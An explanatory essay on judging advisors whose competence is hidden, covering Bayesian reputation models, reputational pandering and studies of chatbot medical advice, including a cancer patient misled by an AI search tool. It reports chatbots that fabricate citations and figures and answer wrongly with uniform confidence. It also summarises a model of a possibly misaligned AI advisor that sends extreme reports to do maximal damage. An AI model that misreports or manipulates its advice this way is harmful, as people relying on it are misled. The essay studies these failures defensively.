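# Trusting advisors whose competence cannot be seen: signalling, reputation and overtrust in human and AI advice

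## The problem of judging an advisor who knows more than you

People often act on advice that they cannot check. A patient takes a drug because a doctor recommends it, or a juror believes one engineer over another. The *advisor*, a person or an AI system, knows more about the matter than the *audience*, who must decide whether to follow the advice. The advisor, or the company that built it, may also know more about how good its advice usually is. Economists study this as a problem of asymmetric information, and philosophers ask when a layperson can reasonably believe an expert. Since chatbots came into wide use, computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name "overreliance".

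Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, faced this problem in 2024. He had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often moves slowly, and his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. Riley had been asking Perplexity, an AI search engine that answers in prose and cites sources, about his illness. He became convinced that he had Richter's Transformation, a rare and aggressive complication, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. His oncologist saw no sign of it in his blood tests or scans, according to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Riley tried to check by reading papers that Perplexity cited, as well as he could without medical training, and texted his son that the evidence was "crystal clear". His son, Ben, emailed two researchers whose work appeared in the Perplexity report. One of them,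 David Bond, found citations to studies that had little to do with the question, percentages that looked invented, and a summary of his own research that he could not recognise. Both researchers advised Riley to listen to his oncologist. He began treatment only when his health was failing, was by then too frail to continue it, and died in December 2025.

Ben Riley writes in *The role of AI in the death of my father* that he does not think AI killed his father, who feared hospitals and might well have found other research to rely on. The case is therefore poor evidence of how much harm chatbots do, but it shows the problem clearly. A man with around 50 published research articles, who knew better than to trust AI blindly, got contradictory answers from two advisors and could not tell from his own knowledge which was right. Many people could have the same experience. KFF (2026) found in a poll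 that 32% of US adults turn to AI for health information and advice. In a later poll, KFF found that most AI users feel confident that they can tell true health information from false.

### Competence, honesty and interest

*Competence* here means how often an advisor's reports on a given kind of question would be correct if they were sincere. It is separate from honesty and from conflict of interest. A hypothetical surgeon who can tell correctly, nine times in ten, whether a knee needs an operation has a competence of 0.9. If she is paid per operation and recommends surgery to everyone, her competence is still 0.9, but her recommendation no longer helps anyone decide.

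Much of the economic theory of advice is about conflicts of interest like that surgeon's fee. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys the field, which usually starts from a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their model the expert observes the truth perfectly, and the audience knows this, but the two disagree about how the audience should act. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert's message can then at best reveal the range in which the truth lies, and that communication gets less noisy as the two sides' interests come closer. In Sobel's 1985 model, the audience does not know whether the expert is a "friend" or an "enemy". The two deal with each other repeatedly and the truth comes out each time, which makes a reputation for truthfulness worth building.

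The standard set-up in this literature assumes that the expert and the audience agree on how the expert's observations relate to the truth, so the audience knows how competent the expert is. Without that assumption, an advisor may be sincere and want exactly what the audience wants, yet still be wrong more often than the audience supposes. Perplexity, for example, had no evident stake in Riley's refusing treatment. The subject here is uncertain competence, and honesty and interests matter only where they bear on it.

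### Terms

An advisor's claim to be competent is usually *cheap talk*, a message that is equally easy to send whether or not it is true. A chatbot can produce the words "I am certain" just as easily when its answer is false. A *costly signal* is an act that shows competence because it would be too burdensome for an incompetent advisor. For example, a roofer whose roofs hold can afford to promise ten years of free repairs, but a bad roofer would go broke keeping that promise. The signal must cost the incompetent more than the competent, so a marble lobby is no evidence that a bank is good if a bad bank could buy one for the same price. *Reputation* is the audience's current probability that the advisor is competent. If a patient thinks there is a 70% chance that her doctor reads scans well, his reputation with her is 0.7.

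*Overtrust* is believing an advisor is more competent than it is, as when a user thinks a chatbot answers 95% of questions about drug doses correctly but it answers only 70% correctly. *Overreliance* is following advice when one's own judgement or another source would have done better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model although she has the expertise to act differently. The opposite failure, *underreliance*, is ignoring advice that would have beaten one's own judgement, as when a radiologist overrules a reliable tool because it once made a silly mistake.

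Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust, an attitude, is only loosely linked to reliance, a behaviour. Someone in a hurry may follow advice without much believing it. People can also overtrust an advisor without overrelying on it, because overreliance depends on what alternatives they had. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, makes roughly this point in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), where he says that care is hard to afford and to get, and that a chatbot's advice is a good deal better than nothing. KFF found that 19% of people who use AI for health information give the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason.

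An experimenter who only counts how often people's final answers match the advice will include people who already agreed with it. Some experiments therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and compute the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. Someone who guesses 40, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 60 has given it a weight of 0.5. Whether that was too much depends on how good the recommendation was, which the experimenter has to find out separately.

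### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The standard statement of Riley's predicament comes from a philosophy paper, Goldman's (2001) *Experts*, in which a novice hears two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of his own on the subject, or none that he would trust to settle the dispute, and he will not become an expert before he has to choose. A scientist can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with her own, but the novice cannot. Some philosophers hold that people are entitled by default to believe what others tell them, but that does not help someone who has heard two incompatible claims.

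Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. Being widely believed to be an expert makes someone an expert only in the reputational sense. Goldman asks whether a novice can identify experts in the first sense from what he is able to observe, and considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but most of the premises will be what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. He is also badly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion. He may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman considers quickness and smoothness much weaker signs, because practised debaters and coached witnesses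 have them too. Fluent wording from a chatbot is weak evidence for a similar reason.

In a recent experiment, Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, an AI tool for skin diagnosis that explained its answers in plain language. The explanations raised the accuracy of laypeople, who could not assess them, by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady, apparently because they could compare the explanations with what they already knew, but they too deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

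The novice can also ask whether other experts agree. Here Goldman shows with a short piece of probability that numbers alone prove little. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the facts that a first and a second expert believe it. The two opinions together multiply the odds on *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

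The first fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion, and the second is the weight the other expert adds. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first believes, the top and bottom of the second fraction both equal 1 and he adds nothing. He also adds nothing if he sometimes disagrees with the first expert but is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

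Suppose that each expert believes *H* with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds becomes 80% confident in *H* after learning that one expert believes it. Learning that a second, fully independent expert agrees raises his confidence to about 94%, but it stays at 80% if the others are only disciples of the first, however many there are.

Ben Riley's emails were a good use of this kind of evidence, since Bond and the other researcher had not got their view from the oncologist. Asking a second chatbot would probably have been worse, because chatbots learn from large and presumably overlapping collections of web text and may well share mistakes. Patients do not necessarily allow for this. In *When AI Disagrees* (2026), 135 participants talked to a language model playing a doctor, which then offered to consult an AI assistant. Penn State's *AI disagreement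 may shake patient trust in doctors* reports that the assistant's second opinion could affect how credible participants found the doctor.

A credential is indirect evidence that an advisor agrees with other experts, because an authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and propositions it considers fundamental. It is therefore only as reliable as the field behind it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which had strict credentials but, according to Dawes, very doubtful expertise. Exam results are the closest thing a chatbot has to a credential, but an exam may not test the skills the job requires. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* notes that language models get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Yet when Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford had people consult chatbots about medical scenarios, KIOS reports,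 participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step.

Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But both experts may have something to gain, and a bias that runs through a whole field is very hard for an outsider to detect. Goldman also separates lying from sincere bias, which matters for the definition of competence. A researcher who lies for her sponsor may be as competent as ever, but if the money has biased her honest beliefs, she is less competent, because her sincere reports are wrong more often.

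Goldman thinks that the last kind, the expert's track record, may be the best. To use it, a novice has to know which past answers were right, and Goldman argues that this is possible because a claim can be esoteric at one time and plain to everybody later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that the machine runs again after the repair. But records are seldom at hand (a juror cannot go and collect them), and even a good record can mislead. For Riley, the outcome that would have settled the dispute could only come after the decision.

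Not everyone accepts that such evidence is enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem, though it grants that Goldman had good reason to have novices assess the testifiers rather than the issue. Goldman's own verdict is mixed. He establishes two fairly modest claims, that a novice can sometimes verify expertise without acquiring it and that experts the novice has verified can vouch for others.

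### Why an AI system's competence is private

*Private competence* is competence that the advisor or its developer knows more about than the audience does. A human specialist usually has some idea of how good she is at a given task. Knowledge of a chatbot's competence is spread across several places, and the user sees very little of it.

The developer of an AI advisor holds some of the information users need to judge it. The developer tests the model before release, decides which results to publish, and knows what data the model was trained on. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues could not establish exactly what data the chatbots of 2023 were trained on. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, they argue that this opacity, together with the opacity of the algorithm, makes it hard for users to match their trust to the system's trustworthiness.

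A language model generates text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Researchers can try to estimate the model's confidence in an answer from those probabilities, or by asking the same question many times and checking how much the answers agree. Ibrahim and colleagues call such methods promising but find that reliable estimates remain difficult. The user normally sees only the answer, and according to Ibrahim and colleagues, current models tend to use confident wording and do not reliably express uncertainty. Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai, who studies how chatbots handle medical misinformation, told Live Science that an unsure doctor will hedge or order another test, whereas a model gives right and wrong answers with the same confidence.

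An advisor's competence can also vary from case to case. KIOS describes a study in which chatbots under-triaged 52% of emergency cases, treating the patient's condition as less serious than it was. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but made mistakes in more complicated cases, where it had to judge how long a patient could wait.

Small changes in wording also matter. Two of Bean's participants described the same life-threatening condition. The one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" was told to go to an emergency room, and the other was told to take aspirin and stay home. In Omar's study, models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when they were written in the casual style of an internet forum and 46% of the time when the same claims were written like a hospital note. A patient can hardly know whether her wording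 will lead to good or bad advice, and for an unusual question the developer may not know either.

A general reputation is a poor guide to a particular answer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an "illusion of universal competence" that general-purpose systems can foster, and cite research in which people struggled to predict a model's performance in one domain from its successes in another. Joe Riley had used Perplexity for baseball schedules and mortgage advice before he asked it about leukaemia, but he could learn next to nothing from those earlier answers about its competence in oncology.

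An AI advisor's competence also changes from one version to the next. OpenAI pointed out that Bean's study had used an older version of ChatGPT, and said it had since corrected some of the problems. OpenAI may be right, but a patient who reads about the study cannot tell how large the correction was, or whether it covers her symptoms, unless somebody reruns the test on the version she is using.

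## How one report changes belief in both the claim and the source

A report gives its audience evidence about both the claim and the advisor. A passenger whose neighbour says that the train is running ten minutes late will expect to arrive late. If he says that the train runs on seawater, she will doubt his reliability and barely change her beliefs about trains. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a report should change each belief.

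The simplest calculations assume that the advisor is honest. Valsecchi describes this as the Bayesian approach to expertise, in which the audience treats an expert's opinion like the result of an experiment and must judge how reliable the experiment was. Game theorists ask instead what the advisor will choose to say, and Valsecchi finds the results of the two approaches very poorly connected.

### Updating on a report

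Suppose that an advisor tells an audience whether some claim is true or false. With probability *r* the advisor is competent, and competent advisors are always right. Otherwise the advisor is a quack who says "true" half the time at random. The audience gives the claim a probability of *p* and then hears "true". Either the advisor is competent and the claim is true, which has probability *rp*, or the advisor is a quack who happened to say "true", which has probability (1 − *r*)/2. Bayes' rule then gives

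$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{p(1+r)/2}{rp + (1-r)/2}$$

$$P(\text{advisor is competent} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-r)/2}$$

For example, suppose *r* is 50% and the audience thinks the claim is 20% likely. In 100 such cases, 50 advisors are competent, and 10 of them say "true" because the claim is true. Of the 50 quacks, 25 say "true", and 5 of those are right by luck. The audience therefore hears "true" 35 times. The claim is true in 15 of those cases and the advisor is competent in 10, so hearing "true" raises the audience's belief in the claim from 20% to 43% and lowers its belief that the advisor is competent from 50% to 29%.

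If the audience thinks the claim is 80% likely, the same report raises its belief to 92% and the advisor's reputation to 62%. The table gives the results for other starting beliefs, always with the advisor's reputation at 50% before the report.

| Belief in the claim before | Belief after hearing "true" | Advisor's reputation after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9% |
| 20% | 43% | 29% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
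| 80% | 92% | 62% |
| 95% | 98% | 66% |

The report multiplies the audience's odds on the claim by (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), which is 3 here whatever the audience believed before. It multiplies the odds that the advisor is competent by 2*p*, so the advisor's reputation rises when *p* is above one half and falls when it is below. The audience reasons correctly when it rewards agreement, but an advisor who wants to look competent can exploit this. If the audience thinks a claim is 20% likely, a competent advisor who correctly says "true" sees their reputation fall to 29%, while a quack who says "false" sees theirs rise to 62%.

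How much an advisor's reputation gains from agreeing with the audience depends on how likely a quack was to say the same thing. If quacks say "true" with probability *a* instead of one half, the report multiplies the odds on competence by *p*/*a*, where *p* is the audience's prior belief in the claim. Suppose a burglary has ten equally likely suspects, and quacks name one at random. When an advisor names the gardener, the audience's belief that the gardener did it jumps from 10% to 55%, but the advisor's reputation stays at 50% because a competent advisor and a quack were each 10% likely to name him. If quacks know what the audience expects and say it 80% of the time, agreeing with an 80% belief does not improve an advisor's reputation.

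The report also makes the two beliefs depend on each other. The 43% in the first example combines a 29% chance that the advisor is competent, in which case the claim is certainly true, with a 71% chance that the advisor is a quack, in which case the claim is only 20% likely. Anything that later improves the advisor's reputation therefore makes the claim more believable. If the advisor then says three unrelated things, each of which the audience already thinks 80% likely, the advisor's reputation rises from 29% to 62% and belief in the original claim rises from 43% to 70%, although nobody has offered new evidence for it. This reasoning is sound only if the advisor is equally competent on all four subjects, which is a poor assumption about a chatbot.

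### Models of an unreliable source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have used a model of this kind, in which a source is either fully reliable or a randomiser. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* applies a related model to several sources, each reporting independently on a different item of information. Every source is more reliable than a randomiser but less reliable than a truth-teller. The model is meant to show why some sets of reports raise our confidence more than others.

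Independent sources can also restore the reputation of an advisor who has said something implausible. In the 20% example, one report of "true" leaves the claim's probability at 43% and the advisor's reputation at 29%. If a second, independent advisor with the same starting reputation also says "true", the claim rises to 69% and the first advisor's reputation to 46%. A third such report raises them to 87% and 58%, so the first advisor has a better reputation than before speaking. Advisors who only repeat the first one, like Goldman's disciples, would change neither figure.

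Erik Olsson, another philosopher, works with a model in which a source may also be worse than chance. The audience assigns a probability to every level of reliability, from always wrong to always right, and revises these probabilities after each report. Oddly, the same report can then move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. For example, two neighbours might disagree about whether a new bypass has reduced traffic. Ann thinks it 80% likely and Bob 20%. Neither knows anything about the local newspaper, so both consider every level of reliability equally likely and expect the paper to be right half the time. The paper then reports that the bypass has reduced traffic. Ann now expects the paper to be right 60% of the time and Bob expects 40%. When the paper next reports that the mayor will resign, which both had thought 50% likely, Ann moves up to 60% and Bob moves down to 40%.

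Ann and Bob read the same two stories and reasoned correctly, yet they now disagree about the mayor because they already disagreed about a road. A 2012 paper by James Andreoni and Tymofiy Mylovanov, cited in Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), examines this kind of divergence, which can arise when people are uncertain about two things at once, such as the facts and the speaker's expertise.

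### Whether to judge a source by what it says

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) distinguishes two ways of deciding how far to trust a source. In an outcome-based strategy, the audience waits until the truth is known and checks whether the source was right. In a belief-based strategy, the audience checks how well the report fits what it already believes. For example, someone who hears that the Earth is flat will think this very slightly more likely than before and the speaker less reliable. The paper calls the belief-based strategy intuitive and cites an experiment by Collins, Hahn, von Gerber and Olsson as evidence that people use it. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and co-authors have also simulated how accurate people's beliefs would be under each strategy.

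The main argument for the belief-based strategy is that it follows from Bayes' rule and that the audience often has no other information to use. It also gives the right answers if the audience's initial beliefs are well calibrated. When claims that the audience thinks are 20% likely turn out true 20% of the time, 29% of the advisors who endorse them are competent, as the audience supposes.

Critics worry that the strategy entrenches error, and the same arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose the audience is badly misinformed about a subject, so that claims it thinks 20% likely are in fact true 80% of the time. Of the advisors who endorse such a claim, 62% are competent, but the audience thinks only 29% are. It prefers the advisors who deny the claim, although only 29% of them are competent. More reports make the problem worse. If a competent advisor truthfully contradicts the audience on five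 such claims, the audience's estimate of the chance that the advisor is competent falls from 50% to about 1%, and it dismisses the person best placed to correct it.

However, the fall to 1% depends on treating the five opinions as unrelated. People's opinions on a subject are often right or wrong together, because they came from the same teacher or theory. Suppose the audience allows a 20% chance that its whole view of the subject is wrong, in which case all five opinions are wrong. A competent advisor would then contradict all five with probability 20%, whereas a quack who guesses would do so with probability 1 in 32. After the fifth contradiction, the advisor's reputation is 86%. An audience that takes seriously the possibility that its whole view is wrong can therefore recognise an expert who disagrees with it about everything.

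But a quack with a consistent theory can produce the same pattern. If every quack advocated the full contrarian theory, the five contradictions would leave the advisor's reputation at 17%. The audience therefore has to know whether quacks in the field tend to contradict themselves or hold a consistent theory.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Ann and Bob's newspaper repeats its story about the bypass, with the same chance of error each time. They should not change their minds about the bypass, because a paper they know nothing about was as likely to be wrong both times as right both times. But they could easily treat trust in the paper and belief in the bypass as two separate numbers. Ann would then take the second story as fresh evidence from a paper that is right 60% of the time and move from 80% to 86%, while Bob would take it as evidence from a paper that is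 usually wrong and move from 20% to 14%. Each would be using their opinion about the bypass to support that same opinion, and more repetition would drive them further apart.

People also trust congenial sources more than plausibility can justify. Hörner and Onuchic report an experiment by Michael Thaler in which subjects first guessed a quantity, giving a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. Both messages were equally plausible to them, so *p* was one half and neither should have changed their trust in the source. Yet they judged the source more likely to be truthful when the message suited their politics.

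The belief-based strategy is therefore only as reliable as the audience's own knowledge of the subject. An engineer who hears a stranger misstate Ohm's law is right to stop trusting him. Goldman's novice has no opinion he would trust to settle the dispute, so his *p* should be near one half, and an answer of "true" or "false" with no reasons given should barely change the advisor's reputation. Even if the novice has a strong hunch, he should hesitate to trust an advisor more for sharing it.

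### When to follow advice

A patient or a juror eventually has to act, and must decide whether the advisor is good enough to follow. Suppose that competent advisors are right 90% of the time, incompetent ones 50%, and the audience 65% when it decides alone. An advisor who is competent with probability *r* is right with probability 0.5 + 0.4*r*. This exceeds 0.65 only if *r* is above 37.5%. In general, if competent advisors are right with probability *g*, incompetent ones with probability *b* and the audience with probability *h*, the audience should follow when

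$$r > \frac{h - b}{g - b}$$

Better-informed audiences should be harder to convince. Someone who is right 80% of the time without advice should follow an advisor only if *r* is above 75%, while someone who can only guess should follow any advisor with some chance of being competent.

Under this rule, misjudging *r*, the share of advisors who are competent, reduces accuracy only when the true and believed values fall on opposite sides of 37.5%. If only 20% of advisors are competent, following one gives the right answer 58% of the time, which is 7 percentage points worse than deciding alone. An audience that believes 50% are competent will follow anyway, expecting to be right 70% of the time. An audience that believes 30% are competent is also overtrusting, but it ignores the advice and loses no accuracy. Undertrust can do more harm. An audience that believes 30% are competent when 80% are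 loses 17 percentage points by deciding alone.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) offers one basis for the starting value of *r*: other people are in general mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things that we don't. Relying on their competence should therefore benefit us, perhaps even if we do it blindly, and Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is the greater danger. Some psychologists go further and hold that people believe what they hear by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants made-up facts about Hopi words, each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true.

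Sperber and colleagues doubt that this shows much, because it made no difference to anyone whether "a Monishna is a star" was false. Later experiments used statements such as "Patrick is a good father", where it is useful to learn that the statement is false, and found no automatic acceptance. People may well start from a fairly generous *r* and check claims more carefully when something depends on them. Starting generously makes sense for everyday matters, where most people are about equally competent. It is riskier for oncology, where advisors can differ enormously in competence.

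A single threshold also ignores that people know some things better than others. Suppose the audience is right 80% of the time on half the questions and can only guess on the other half, so it still averages 65%. An advisor with an *r* of 50% is right 70% of the time on both halves. Following the advisor on every question gives 70% accuracy, while following only on the hard half gives 75%. Following only on the easy half gives 60%, even though the audience takes the advice just as often as when it follows only on the hard half.

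*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) scores people who work with an AI in a way that separates how often they defer to it from how well they choose when to defer. Its benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who uses the information on display to pick whichever answer, the human's or the AI's, has the higher expected score. The framework also counts how often the real person switched from their own answer to the AI's, and calculates how well they would have done by deferring equally often but in the cases where the AI had the largest expected advantage. A simple count of agreement with the AI would not distinguish people who defer too often from people who defer in the wrong cases.

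### Limiting the influence of extreme reports

The incompetent advisors discussed so far guess. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers one that could do much more harm. An advisor, such as an AI system, observes something about the state of the world and reports how likely it thinks each possibility is. With a known probability α the advisor is aligned, meaning it reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it may send any message. The audience also has some information of its own, and looks for the rule that gives the best average result if a misaligned advisor does as much damage as it can.

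Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always uses what they call a *trust region*. The audience accepts reports inside the region at face value and combines them with its own information by Bayes' rule. It replaces any report outside the region with the closest belief on the boundary, where closeness depends on what is at stake in the decision. For a true-or-false question, the region is an interval around the audience's prior belief. If the interval runs from 30% to 70%, the audience treats a report of 55% as 55% and a report of 99% as 70%.

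If an audience reacted strongly to extreme reports, a misaligned adviser could easily do harm. An aligned adviser rarely holds such extreme beliefs, so capping them loses little. The region of beliefs grows as α rises, but it excludes the most extreme ones unless alignment is certain.

One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to send a patient for further tests. She has her own impression from an interview, and an AI system has analysed an x-ray. In the simplest version, sickness and health are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The lower end of the trust region, for α above one half, is then

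$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)} - (1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

and the upper end is one minus this. At 75% alignment the region runs from about 36% to 64%, and at 90% from about 24% to 76%. Even at 99% the doctor should treat no report as stronger than about 92%.

Suppose that α is 75%, the AI reports a 99% chance that the patient is sick, and the doctor's own estimate is 30%. If she took the report at face value and combined it with her own estimate, she would put the chance of sickness at about 98%. With the report capped at 64%, she puts it at 43% and does not order the tests. If her own estimate had been 40%, the capped report would have raised it to 54% and she would have ordered them. The AI's report can change her decision when she is already in some doubt, but it cannot determine the decision alone. If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the whole region shifts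 upwards, so she gives more credence to alarming reports and less to reassuring ones.

For a true-or-false question, the doctor should ignore the advisor if α is one half or less, because a hostile advisor can then cancel out the honest reports by reversing them. A quack who guesses cannot do this, so in the earlier model a report from an advisor with only a 20% chance of being competent still multiplies the odds on a claim by 1.5. Misleading the audience gets harder when there are more than two possibilities, and Dworczak and Smolin show that the minimum useful α can fall as low as one divided by the number of possibilities. With ten candidate diagnoses, it could be as low as 10%.

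Capping is not always the best response. Dworczak and Smolin find that an audience with no information of its own and only two options should nearly always accept every report or ignore them all. Suppose a patient must choose whether to have an operation, and the expected gain from the cases where it helps is three times the expected loss from the cases where it harms. She should follow the adviser only if α is above 75%, and otherwise have the operation. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a designer chooses what information to let an AI use. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, the best policy moves from full trust through a series of hedges to full distrust. Full distrust is best once the worst case has more than half the weight.

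These results are about hostile advisors and are too pessimistic for an AI that is only sometimes wrong. An advisor who is infallible with probability 75% and otherwise guesses should be able to move an audience from 50% to 87.5%, beyond the 64% cap in the doctor's case. Uncertainty about competence still limits what one report can do, because an advisor who sounds certain may still be guessing. The case for the stricter 64% cap is that the audience may not know how the system will fail. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that organisations write the rule down in advance, so that a near-certain output triggers a second reading or another test.

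To write such a rule, a hospital would need to know α, and the model assumes that it does. At 60% alignment, the doctor's trust region runs only from about 45% to 55%, so the AI is hardly worth consulting. If the hospital wrongly assumed 90%, it would let the same system move its doctors as far as 76%.

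## Why advisors who want to look competent distort their reports

Advisors can mislead an audience without being hostile or ignorant. Analysts, consultants and politicians benefit from being thought well informed, so they have a reason to give the report that will make them look competent, even if their evidence supports a different one. Economists study this as *reputational cheap talk*, in which lying carries no direct penalty and the advisor's only reward is a reputation. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses the problem in a general form, building on a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein.

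### When the payoff is reputation itself

In the model, an advisor receives a private *signal*, which is evidence about some state of the world. Competent advisors receive more accurate signals. The advisor then sends the audience a message, which need not match the signal and cannot be verified at the time. Later the audience learns the true state, compares it with the message and revises the advisor's reputation by Bayes' rule. The advisor cares only about that reputation, not about what the audience does with her advice, so she has no conflict of interest like the surgeon's fee. In the basic version, she does not know how competent she is either. She and the audience start with the same estimate of her competence and the same belief about the state.

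If advisors are either competent or not, one who has seen signal *s* and is thinking of sending message *m* expects a reputation of

$$V(m \mid s) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\, P(\text{competent} \mid m, x)$$

where *x* runs over the possible states. The first factor comes from her own evidence. The second depends on how the audience interprets her messages, and so on whether it thinks she is honest. Honesty is an *equilibrium* if an advisor cannot gain by lying to an audience that believes her.

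A hypothetical financial analyst has to say whether a company will make a profit this year. Everyone already thinks a profit is 80% likely. An analyst's research is right 90% of the time if she is good and 50% of the time if she is bad. Half of all analysts are good, and no analyst knows which kind she is. On average, then, an analyst's research is right 70% of the time.

This analyst's research points to a loss, but that raises the chance of a loss from 20% to only 37%, so her research is probably wrong. If the audience assumes she reports what she found, her reputation will go from 50% to 64% if her report proves right and to 17% if it proves wrong. Her expected reputation is 0.37 × 64% + 0.63 × 17%, or about 34%, if she reports a loss and 47% if she reports a profit, so she reports a profit.

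An analyst whose research points to a profit expects a reputation of 60% if she says so and 21% if she denies it. Every analyst therefore reports a profit, whatever she has found. The audience can work this out, so in equilibrium it learns nothing from the report and the analyst's reputation stays at 50%.

This is *pandering*, shading a report towards what the audience already believes. In the earlier calculations, the audiences that rewarded agreement had not yet learned the truth. Here the audience waits until it knows the truth and gives credit only for accuracy, but the analyst still panders because siding with the general opinion gives her the best chance of being right.

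*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) shows that an advisor in this two-state model can be honest only if the prior belief lies between 1 − *r* and *r*, where *r* is her average accuracy. For the analyst, that range is 30% to 70%. If everyone had thought a profit was 60% likely, research pointing to a loss would have raised the probability of a loss to 61%. She would then have expected a reputation of 46% from reporting that finding and 35% from hiding it.

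Pandering does not always hurt the audience. Even when the analyst's research points to a loss, a profit is still 63% likely, so an investor who only wants to bet on the more likely outcome would bet on a profit anyway. But a bank that refuses loans when the chance of a loss is above 30% would want to know about the research, because it puts that chance at 37%. Anyone who consults two analysts would also want to know what their research shows. If both analysts' research independently points to a loss, a loss is 58% likely, yet both report a profit.

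The analyst gains nothing on average from distorting her report either. As long as the audience understands how analysts behave, her expected reputation before she does her research is 50%, whether or not analysts are honest. If analysts could bind themselves to report what they find, they would be no worse off and their audience would be better informed.

### How much information survives

Most evidence comes in degrees, which makes full honesty much harder to sustain. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously and reveal something about competence, full honesty is an equilibrium only for very special combinations of prior belief and payoff.

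For example, suppose everyone expects a company's sales to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's evidence, taken alone, suggests 6%. Her evidence is noisy, so her best estimate is 4%. The audience will think better of her if her evidence proves close to the truth. If it takes her report at face value, she does best to say that her evidence suggested 4%. But an audience that expected this would read "4%" as 6%, so she would have to say "3%" to make it think her evidence suggested 4%. This shading would stop only if every forecaster said "2%", so the audience cannot recover her exact evidence in equilibrium.

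The audience can still learn roughly what she found. If growth rates and errors follow bell curves, there is always an equilibrium in which the forecaster says only whether her evidence lies above or below 2%. Suppose that growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points and her evidence is equally noisy. Hearing "above" then raises the audience's estimate to about 3.1%, whether her evidence suggested 3% or 9%. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) analyse a related case in which advisors never send more than two distinct messages in equilibrium, however many are available, so they can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. An audience that understands this will not be misled on average, but it will learn less than the advisor could have told it.

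Advisors can be fully honest if nobody has any prior idea of the answer, because there is then no expected answer to move their reports towards. They can also be honest if their evidence is either exactly right or worthless. For example, if the combination a locksmith remembers for a safe is either the true one or a random one, she should report it, because no other combination is more likely to open the safe.

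Pandering gets worse when advisors hear each other. Suppose ten analysts with an average accuracy of 70% speak in turn, and a profit and a loss are equally likely at the start. If the first two report a profit, the audience's belief in a profit rises to 84%. That is outside the range in which an analyst will be honest, so the other eight report a profit whatever they have found. Their agreement gives the audience no more evidence than the agreement of Goldman's disciples, even though each analyst did her own research.

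The Talmud has the lesser judges speak first in capital cases, so that they do not defer to their seniors. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this order is not always best, because several juniors who agree can keep a better-informed senior from giving an independent view. They also construct a committee that makes worse decisions when one member becomes better informed, whatever the order of speaking. If the prior belief is evenly balanced, asking all members for their views before they hear each other avoids the problem.

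### When advisors know how good they are

Many advisors have some idea of their own competence, and this can make dissent a sign of competence. Suppose the analysts know whether they are good or bad, and everyone starts out thinking a profit 80% likely, as in the earlier case. When her research points to a loss, a good analyst thinks a loss 69% likely, while a bad one, whose research is no better than a coin toss, still thinks it 20% likely. If each reported the outcome she thought more likely, only good analysts would predict a loss. Predicting a loss would then prove an analyst's competence even if the prediction turned out wrong, so bad analysts would want to predict one too.

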